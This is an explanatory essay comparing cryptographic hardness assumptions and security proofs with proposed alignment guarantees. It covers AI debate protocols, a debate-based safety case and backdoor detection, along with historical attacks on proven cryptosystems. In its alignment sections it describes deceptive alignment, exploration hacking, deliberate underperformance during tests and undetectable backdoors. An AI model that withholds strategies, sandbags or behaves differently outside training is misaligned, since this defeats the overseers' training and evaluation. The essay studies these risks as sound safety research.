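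*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. It has no practical use yet, because for a million numbers the new 3SUM exponent by itself would save only about 1 percent of the steps, and the algorithm's enormous constant factors outweigh that saving.

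The reductions are still valid, and theorists can now use them in the other direction. A reduction from 3SUM to a problem B was evidence that B is hard, but it also turns any fast algorithm for B into a fast one for 3SUM. This is how one new algorithm for finding triangles in networks sped up dozens of other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that the hypotheses "were made to be tested." Some problems lost their evidence of hardness without gaining a faster algorithm. For instance, there is no longer a good reason to think that finding three of n points that lie on a line must take about n² steps.

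The algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

They also pointed to a possible warning sign in the fast methods long known for 3SUM and shortest paths in some more powerful models of computation. Researchers knew of no such methods for satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, which suggested that it might be safer. But later the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each produced an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about satisfiability.

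Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that many results still hold in slightly weaker form under an older assumption from 1990, and discussed what to fall back on if that one fails. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that methods of this type give no gain on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

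### The lattice results of 30 November

The next assumption to weaken is used in deployed systems. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with AI, for certain structured lattices. It exploits the lattices' structure, which the best practical attacks had essentially ignored, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

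If a lattice has k blocks of size n, the attack's running time is roughly n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For fixed k, this grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security, which avoids the growth in n that would favor the attack most. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that attacking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Other known attacks need far fewer operations, but even those are far from feasible.

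Just before the paper's publication, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that these structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. After seeing the paper, he added in an update that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can handle extra blocks more efficiently (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, stressed that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break a scheme. Both are right, because a theorem about ever larger keys loses its force when the underlying problem turns out to be easier, but an attacker faces a key of one particular size, and the difficulty of breaking it depends on the number of operations required.

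NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG was more cautious and expected the attack to improve soon, though not necessarily enough to threaten the standards. It still advised organisations to keep switching to them, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

### How well the response worked

The response to the published result was quick and mostly orderly. Anthropic showed its findings to cryptographers two weeks before publication, so an independent estimate and practical advice were ready on the day. Keeping the paper secret went less well. One of the people briefed posted a cryptographic fingerprint of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson recounts that someone then used AI to guess plausible titles until one matched the fingerprint.

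On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography currently in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that their models had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they would not publish their methods.

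No official source has named an algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts bound to secrecy while others guess that RSA or elliptic curves are affected. Withholding the details gives defenders time they need. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing their systems before the first half of 2027. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the findings as they checked Chen's, and from finding out which related systems share the weakness.

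Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency has halted the companies' research on cryptography and wants to see future findings first. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries may make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the outcome, but the history of public contests supports her position.

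### What failed attacks are worth

A failed attack is stronger evidence for an assumption when the attackers were more likely to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose experts give a new assumption a 20 percent chance of being false, and twenty years of research fails to refute it. If that research had a 90 percent chance of exposing a false assumption, the chance that this one is false falls to about 2 percent. If the research had only a 50 percent chance, it falls to about 11 percent.

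The results of 2026 suggest that the lower figure is more accurate for some problems. People had the pieces of the 3SUM algorithm for more than forty years and did not put them together. But successful attacks get more attention than failed ones, so a list of broken assumptions makes the rest look weaker than they are. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence of their security. To judge such evidence, outsiders need to know how hard the company tried, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Even with those details, one model's failure to find an attack may mean little once a stronger model is available.

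Engineers can prepare for an assumption to fail without knowing which one it will be. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) covers ways to build systems so that their algorithms can be replaced without interrupting service. CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes that depend on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme's assumption has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. But an AI that gets better at mathematics in general could weaken both at once, so the real chance is probably higher.

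## What assumptions could guarantees about AI systems rest on?

Cryptographers can plan for an assumption to fail because they have written it down and know which systems depend on it. Alignment researchers have no assumption comparable to the hardness of factoring, but they have proved some theorems about AI systems under stated conditions. The most developed ones concern hidden flaws in trained models and debates between AI systems.

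### Two debaters and a weak judge

Developers often train a model by rewarding good answers, which is difficult when they can't tell which answers are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and they take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. For example, if the question is where the judge should go on holiday, one system, Alice, might say Alaska and the other, Bob, might say Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument and can ignore everything else about the two places. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

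Irving and colleagues supported debate with a comparison to interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. Debate adds a second prover who gains by exposing the first one's false claims. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer only questions in the class P. If one adviser gives it solutions to check, it can answer questions in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, and a number of rounds that may also grow polynomially, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

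Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Nobody could directly count the primes of up to 300 digits, but a debate about their number would take only about 1,000 rounds.

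But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, and it does not show that training would produce perfect players. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy. In their one experiment, which was small, debate raised the accuracy of a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

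### An error that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a liar can exploit that. Let x be the product of two large secret primes, as in RSA. Both debaters can quickly test x and see that it is not prime. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which one, he would have to factor x, and RSA is secure only if that is hard.

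Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it came up in debates between people. The method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids it and lets the honest side win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out their whole argument. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining every piece of the code in advance.

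Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks her case into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
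4. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and they continue until a human can check the claim directly.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims that a human could check, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rates each as 90 percent likely to be true. If Alice picks one at random and says Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

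Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward near zero if she always lies, and who needs only moderately more computation than she does. An honest Alice can secure a positive reward if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

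Pr[the conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most of them did. To overturn it, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. If the critic picks them at random, each favourable study has a ¼ chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 1,000 steps fails if any step does. If one random step is wrong, each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

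If Alice knows a true answer but has no stable argument for it, she loses. This makes the protocol safe but less useful, and nobody knows how many important questions it would leave unanswered.

The guarantee also requires extra computation. If Alice splits each claim into q subclaims, the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so developers could not run it on the questions they want to use debate for. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob.

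### What the debate safety case requires

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for one particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They imagined an AI agent that does AI research in an isolated data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then its operators reset the data centre. The main danger is that it sabotages the research with false results. Their argument has four parts:

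1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

For the last step, suppose sabotage would take 50 bad actions in one run, and the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1 percent. It would make about ten errors, too few for sabotage. The argument fails if a single action could do great damage or if the agent can coordinate its errors across runs.

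The case also depends on three assumptions. The first is that the debate rules defeat obfuscated arguments, which for prover-estimator debate depends on stability. The second is that human judges are reliable enough. Random mistakes average out during training, but the agent would learn to exploit a bias that the judges share. The third is that the debaters do not avoid strategies that would earn high rewards. A debater might withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning of it, and training can't reinforce a move that the debater never makes. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and know of no reliable way to rule it out.

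In their diagram of the argument, Buhl and colleagues left blank the evidence for stability and for their hunch that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong. Earlier experiments found that debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when there was little or no such gap. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even so, it gives other researchers specific claims to challenge.

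*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases have drifted from the industrial practice they are based on. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers mostly use one to justify a finished system. This criticism applies less to the debate proposal, which specifies how to train the agent.

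### Looking for a hidden trigger

Exploration hacking would be one way for a model to keep its bad behaviour out of training. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well while it seems to be in training and badly when it detects signs that it is not. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this possibility by comparing it to a backdoor, a change to a model that makes it misbehave on a secret trigger.

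Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect from the model alone, under cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues gave the defender an easier task, which is to examine one particular input and decide whether it is the trigger. The game goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is and an original function f that answers yes or no.
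2. A random draw from those inputs picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original.

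A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The defender trains several new models on small random samples of the suspect function's answers and takes their majority vote on the given input. If f\* differs from f on one input in a million, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance of including a changed answer. The new models therefore tend to predict f's answer, and the defender raises an alarm if the suspect function's answer differs from the vote. The method is efficient for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples.

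For decision trees, the defender doesn't need to train anything. A decision tree runs a series of checks on an input, such as whether its third bit is 1, until it reaches an end point that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any particular end point that takes 20 checks. In a tree with 1,000 end points, therefore, at most 0.1 percent of inputs go through 20 or more checks. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually takes many checks to pick them out, so the defender can count the checks each input goes through.

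Christiano and colleagues proved their negative result for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. They assumed that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Their attacker starts with a program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking bits. The attacker flips the output bit for the trigger input and replaces the key with one that works on every other input but reveals nothing about the original bit. Obfuscation hides the change, so an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

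In this game, the kind of hard problem that keeps an attacker from reading an encrypted message keeps the defender from finding the flaw. If someone refuted these assumptions, encryption would be weaker, but the proof that some backdoors are undetectable would no longer hold. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a related limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters outside a model cannot always block harmful content.

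### How far the backdoor analogy goes

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that a deceptive model would lose its deceptive behaviour if it often disagreed with an honest one during training, so ε, the rate of disagreement, is probably small enough for defence to be possible. But the positive results assume a randomly drawn trigger, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave when it inferred that training was over. New models trained from its answers might also turn out deceptive, for the same reasons the original did.

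The negative result may also be a poor guide to practice. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a carefully obfuscated circuit, although people already find trained networks very hard to understand. Developers can also watch the whole training process. In the circuit example, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger, and records of training might help in a similar way. ARC sees more promise in defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as counting a decision tree's questions does, but there are few examples so far.

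### Comparing the candidates with factoring

A good shared assumption should be precise and, in Naor's sense, falsifiable. The candidates from debate do less well on both counts than factoring.

| Assumption | Is it precise? | What would refute it? | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring large numbers is hard | Yes | An efficient way to factor them | Decades of public attempts |
| An argument is ρ-stable | Yes, if someone writes the argument formally | Small errors in subclaims that overturn the conclusion too often | Almost none on realistic questions |
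| Human judges have no serious shared bias | Only partly | Repeated wrong verdicts on questions with known answers | A few debate experiments |
| Training did not miss a much better strategy | Only partly | A strategy that earns far more reward | Very few |

Stability is the closest counterpart to the hardness of factoring, which many ciphers rely on. Buhl and colleagues expect most debate protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments to need stability, so many methods could share this assumption. But showing that one argument is unstable doesn't show that the question has no stable argument. Debate needs stable arguments to exist for most of the questions people care about, and nobody has stated that claim precisely enough to refute.

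Outside researchers have begun to examine this work. The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) separately analyses debate as a game, on the grounds that the 2018 proposal lacked a formal analysis. This scrutiny is healthy but very little compared with what factoring has received.

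Even factoring has had an uncertain status since AI companies privately disclosed discoveries in December 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed a new and valid discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite said that no public information showed whether it affected the assumptions behind RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic curves. Still, engineers know which systems they would have to replace if any of these assumptions failed.

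The assumption about exploration differs from the one about factoring in a more basic way, because developers have to reassess it after every training run. Whether training missed a better strategy depends on the particular model, its data and its rewards. Factoring is the same computational problem for everyone, so one person's failed attempt is evidence for everyone else. A model might also perform worse on purpose during a test, a problem that doesn't arise with factoring.

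Developers could still make such assumptions easier to refute. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward then fell sharply, the original training had probably missed good replies. A company could also let outsiders try this and offer a prize for success, much as RSA's inventors published a number for others to factor. Unlike RSA's inventors, the company would need a new contest for each model.

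## Why are systems broken when their cryptography was proved secure?

Attackers have stolen keys and read messages from systems that had security proofs, and they did it without factoring a large number or breaking AES. Even if these problems are as hard as a proof assumes, the proof protects a real system only under four further conditions, each of which has failed in a system that experts trusted. The model must let the adversary see everything a real attacker can see, and it must describe the protocol that people run. The proof must be correct, and the code must do what the protocol requires.

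### Timing attacks

RSA and Diffie-Hellman require a computer to raise a number y to a secret power x. The usual method goes through the bits of x from left to right. At each bit, the computer squares its result so far, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies by y. For x = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the result after each bit is y, y³, y⁶ and y¹³. The computer skips a multiplication at each 0, so the running time depends on the secret.

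In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to use total running times to recover the whole key, not just the number of 1s in it. The attacker records many values of y and how long the computer took with each. An attacker who already knows the first few bits of x can calculate the running result for each y and work out whether the next multiplication would be slightly slow or slightly fast. If the next bit is 1, the computer did that multiplication, so the values of y that make it slow took longer overall on average. If the bit is 0, this pattern is missing. The attacker then uses the same recordings to find the following bit. A wrong guess soon becomes obvious, because the later predictions no longer match the recorded times.

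Kocher tested the idea on a 120 MHz PC, where a multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds and typically varied by only 12 microseconds. With 250 timings, the right guess fitted the measured times better than a wrong one in 88 percent of trials.

In the usual security games, the adversary sees ciphertexts and sometimes decryptions, but can't measure how long the computation takes. Running time, power use and radio emissions are side channels, meaning information that leaks from a running implementation but isn't included in the mathematical model.

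Many engineers still thought web servers were safe from timing attacks, because other work on the same machine would blur the decryption times. In 2003 Brumley and Boneh recovered a server's 1024-bit RSA key across a campus network, with about a million queries over two hours (*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*). The server ran OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that speeds up RSA by calculating separately with each of the two secret primes. The time taken to decrypt a number changes abruptly as the number passes one of these primes, so an attacker can compare times to narrow the range that contains the prime. Suppose the prime is 89 and the attacker knows only that it lies between 64 and 127. The times for 64 and 96 differ noticeably, so the prime lies between them. The times for 64 and 80 are similar, so it is above 80.

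Kocher had already described a defence called blinding. Before decrypting, the computer multiplies the ciphertext by the encryption of a random number, and afterwards it divides that number out, so the attacker no longer knows which number the computer is working on. This uses the same property of RSA that let a rival alter Alice's bid. Blinding adds only about two squarings and two multiplications. Random delays are much less effective. In Kocher's example, delays that typically vary by a full second only raise the number of recordings an attacker needs from a thousand to ten million. OpenSSL offered blinding as an option in 2003, but the common add-on that connected OpenSSL to the Apache web server did not switch blinding on.

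### SSH's error messages

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found a theoretical weakness in its encryption and proved that several slightly altered versions were secure against chosen-ciphertext attack. Seven years later, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson showed in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* how to recover text from OpenSSH, the most popular SSH program. The same attack would have worked on one of the versions that had been proved secure.

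An SSH packet begins with an encrypted 32-bit number that gives its length. The server has to decrypt this number first, because otherwise it cannot tell where the packet ends. Only after the whole packet has arrived does it check the message authentication code, which detects tampering. The attack uses this delay:

1. The attacker copies one encrypted block from a session and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet.
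2. The server decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as a length.
3. The attacker sends random data, one block at a time, until the server reports a bad authentication code.
4. The amount of data sent gives the length, and therefore 32 bits of the decrypted block.

In CBC, the encryption mode that SSH normally used, decrypting a block gives the text combined with the previous ciphertext block. The attacker has seen that ciphertext block and can undo the combination.

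OpenSSH rejected any length above 2¹⁸ bytes, so only about one attempt in 2¹⁸ would succeed, and each failure ended the connection. Without this check, the attack would always work. Albrecht and colleagues never saw this version of the attack work against an unmodified server, although a variant that recovers 14 bits succeeded several times. Even a low success rate matters if a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time.

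The 2002 theorem was correct, but it described a simpler protocol than OpenSSH's. In its model, the adversary submits a complete ciphertext and receives either the message or a single error symbol. The model has no length field, and the adversary cannot deliver a packet in pieces. OpenSSH's replies, however, revealed at which step and after how much data it had rejected the packet.

Cryptographers then changed the model to allow for these partial deliveries. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) used such a model to analyse SSH with counter mode, a different way of using the block cipher. Several years later, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues extended a later model of this kind and proved results about newer encryption options. They also discovered that OpenSSH's patch had left open a variant of the attack in which the attacker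 times the server instead of counting bytes. Their scan in late 2015 found about 131,000 OpenSSH servers that were probably still vulnerable to the original attack.

### A wrong step in the OCB2 proof

OCB2, which Phillip Rogaway published in 2004, encrypts a message and produces a tag that detects tampering, in little more time than encryption alone. It became part of an international standard in 2009. According to its security proof, anyone who could forge a message could also break the underlying block cipher, such as AES. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a way to forge messages that works with any block cipher.

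OCB2 adds a secret mask to each block before encrypting it and adds the same mask again afterwards. For the last block, it instead encrypts the block's length, with a mask added only beforehand, and adds the result to the text. Rogaway's proof showed that the masked cipher is secure as long as nobody uses the same mask in both ways, and that OCB2 is secure if the masked cipher is. Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, explains that Rogaway's paper dealt only briefly with the step joining these two results, and that this step is wrong because the first block of a two-block message and the only block of a one-block message use the same mask in different ways.

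To see how a forger can use this, let E be the block cipher, ⊕ bit-by-bit addition without carrying, and a and b the masks for the first and second blocks. The forger asks for the encryption of a two-block message. The first block is the number 128, which is the length of a block in bits, and the second is any block m. The ciphertext blocks are

c₁ = a ⊕ E(128 ⊕ a) and c₂ = m ⊕ E(128 ⊕ b).

The forger then submits c₁ ⊕ 128 as a one-block ciphertext. The recipient decrypts it by adding E(128 ⊕ a), which leaves a ⊕ 128. The correct tag for a one-block message M is E(M ⊕ a ⊕ b), which here is E(128 ⊕ b). The forger can calculate that value as m ⊕ c₂, so the forgery always succeeds.

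Within weeks, other cryptographers had extended the attack to reading encrypted messages. The repair requires one extra addition per message, and neither the earlier OCB1 nor the later OCB3 has the flaw. Several groups had studied OCB without noticing the problem. Inoue and Minematsu found it while rereading the proof for educational purposes, and at first they tried to fix the proof because they believed the design was secure. This was reasonable, because a design can be secure even if its proof is wrong. In 2012 Minematsu and two colleagues had found an error in the proof for GCM, a far more widely used method, and had replaced the proof with a correct one that gave a weaker guarantee.

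### Heartbleed and KyberSlash

Heartbleed was a programming mistake in OpenSSL, an implementation of TLS. It became public in April 2014, after the faulty code had been in use for two years. TLS has an optional "heartbeat", in which one computer sends a short message and the other returns it to show that the connection still works. The request includes the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as 65,535, and receive almost 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory. This could include passwords and the server's private key. Proofs about TLS did not rule out this mistake because they covered the messages that the protocol prescribes, not the program that handles them.

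A more recent case shows that code can follow the mathematics exactly and still leak. In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) attacked several implementations of Kyber (standardised by NIST as ML-KEM), including the official reference code. To decrypt each bit, Kyber checks whether a secret number t is closer to 0 or to half of 3,329. The reference code doubled t, added 1,664, divided by 3,329 and dropped the fraction. This correctly gives 0 for t = 800 and 1 for t = 900.

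Kudelski Security's *The KyberSlash vulnerability and the crystals go library* explains that the problem was a division. On some processors, the time a division takes depends on the number being divided, which here is secret. Bernstein and colleagues recovered keys on two common small processors, within minutes using one set of divisions and within a few hours using another. Programmers fixed the code by replacing the division with a multiplication and a shift that give the same answer. Kocher had listed division among the risky instructions in 1996.

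### Does "provable security" promise too much?

According to Herley and van Oorschot's summary, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that the words "theorem" and "proof" suggest complete certainty, although the results depend on many conditions and imply nothing about attacks outside the model. Koblitz and Menezes also calculated what some proofs guarantee at recommended key sizes. In one extreme case, the proof guaranteed only that an attack would take longer than a tiny fraction of a second.

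Some cryptographers were scornful. Oded Goldreich wrote in 2006 that it felt ridiculous to answer such a claim. Jean Paul Degabriele, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson, two of whom had attacked SSH, replied more measuredly that no science guarantees its results absolutely. They defended proofs while describing how systems with proofs fail in practice. They conceded that practitioners who treat a proof as absolute may lose confidence in the whole approach when an attack appears.

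The history of SSH supports both sides. One version that Bellare and his co-authors proved secure would have been at least as vulnerable to the 2009 attack as the real protocol. But their paper also contained three versions that resist it, and OpenSSH made one of them, counter mode, its preferred option. Because the theorem was correct and nobody had broken the block cipher, researchers also knew to look for a difference between the model and the real protocol.

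Critics reply, with good reason, that cryptographers kept making similar omissions. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues attacked a version of TLS, and a critic quoted by Herley and van Oorschot called this "a clever variant on the same type of attack" that the proof was meant to exclude. Koblitz and Menezes are right about the name "provable security", but their criticism is much less persuasive as a reason to do without proofs, because an unproved design can fail in all the same ways and also in ways a proof would have ruled out.

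### What the repairs cost

Programmers respond to timing attacks by writing constant-time code, in which secrets never affect which instructions run, which memory addresses the program uses, or how long an instruction takes. For instance, when raising a number to a secret power, the computer multiplies at every bit of the power and discards the result if the bit is 0. For a 256-bit power, this increases the average number of squarings and multiplications by a third, from 384 to 512. Kocher warned that this change is not enough, because the time for each squaring can also vary. Constant-time code stops most known timing attacks, but it depends on compilers and processors that its programmers do not control. In 2022 researchers found that some processors change their clock speed depending on the data, so even constant-time code could leak a key.

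Theorists have also added leakage to their models. In 2003 Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner modelled an adversary who can read a limited number of wires inside a running circuit. Their defence splits each secret bit into random bits that add up to it. With three such bits, an adversary who reads any two learns nothing about the secret. But multiplying two split bits then takes nine small multiplications instead of one, plus fresh random bits. Makers of smart cards use this method, called masking, and it makes attacks much harder. A real chip may still leak more than the model allows, for example if one power measurement depends on all three bits.

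Machine-checked libraries deal with mistakes in code. In 2017 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at Inria and Microsoft published HACL\*, a library of ciphers and related algorithms. A computer checks that each program computes the right function, stays within its own memory, and never uses a secret to choose a branch or a memory address. The developers wrote about three lines of code and proof for every line of C they produced, and that C ran about as fast as good hand-written C. Firefox adopted parts of the library, and Google's Chrome uses verified arithmetic from a project at MIT. These algorithms are far easier to verify than an operating system because they are small. Heartbleed was in the much larger body of code around the ciphers, and most of that code still has no proof.

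The designers of TLS 1.3 asked researchers to analyze it before deployment. They spent four years on more than twenty-five drafts, while researchers tried to prove each design secure or break it. Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated tool to find that one proposed feature would let an attacker impersonate a user, and the designers corrected it before publishing the standard in 2018. The designers also removed the RSA method that Bleichenbacher had attacked and CBC encryption, which had also caused much trouble. Some companies objected to losing the RSA method because they had relied on it to inspect traffic on their own networks. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that when two computers share a key in advance, an attacker can trick one of them into connecting to itself. The proofs had missed this attack because they assumed that each computer always played the same role with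 a given key.

### The same gaps in an alignment proof

A proof about a model of training or oversight would have the same four gaps. The proof can be wrong, as the first version of the prover-estimator debate theorem was. The code can also be wrong. In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward, and overnight a language model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark lowest. A theorem about debate may misdescribe training by assuming debaters that training doesn't produce, or it may omit some way in which a debater can influence the judge. Computers can check proofs, and tests often expose faulty code. Omissions are probably the hardest gap to see in cryptography, because no document lists everything that a model leaves out. In alignment, a misdescription may be just as hard to see. Anyone could check the model of SSH against the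 public standard, which included the length field, but nobody has a comparable description of what a trained model computes. Omissions are also more dangerous in alignment, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including the use of a channel that no researcher has thought of.

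## Why did formally assured operating systems not become standard?

In the early 1970s the US military wanted a proof that a whole operating system would keep secrets, which is much harder to achieve than a verified cipher.

The need for secure operating systems came from time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers but sometimes flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to plan both kinds of flight on one mainframe, which people without security clearance would also use. In 1970 a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation concluded that nobody could make such a system secure with the technology of the time.

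Roger Schell, an Air Force major, complained that Ware's group had listed problems without offering solutions. He commissioned a second panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, which reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). Testers playing the attacker had broken into every system they tried, as MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*. Schell thought that a system that survived might only have faced unimaginative testers. He wanted a mathematical definition of security and a proof that a system met it, the remedy cryptographers later adopted for the same problem with ciphers.

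The panel based its plan on a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach data, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough to analyse and test completely. Schell proposed building it as a security kernel, a small core beneath the rest of the operating system. Mistakes elsewhere could then cause crashes but not expose secrets. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

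### No reading up, no writing down

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation supplied the definition, starting with *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). Their model gives every user, program and file a level, from unclassified up to top secret. Write L(s) for the level of a program s and L(o) for the level of a file o. The two main rules are:

- s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

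For a program running at the secret level, the rules work out as follows:

| Level of the file | Can the program read it? | Can the program write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Yes | No |
| Confidential | Yes | No |
| Secret | Yes | Yes |
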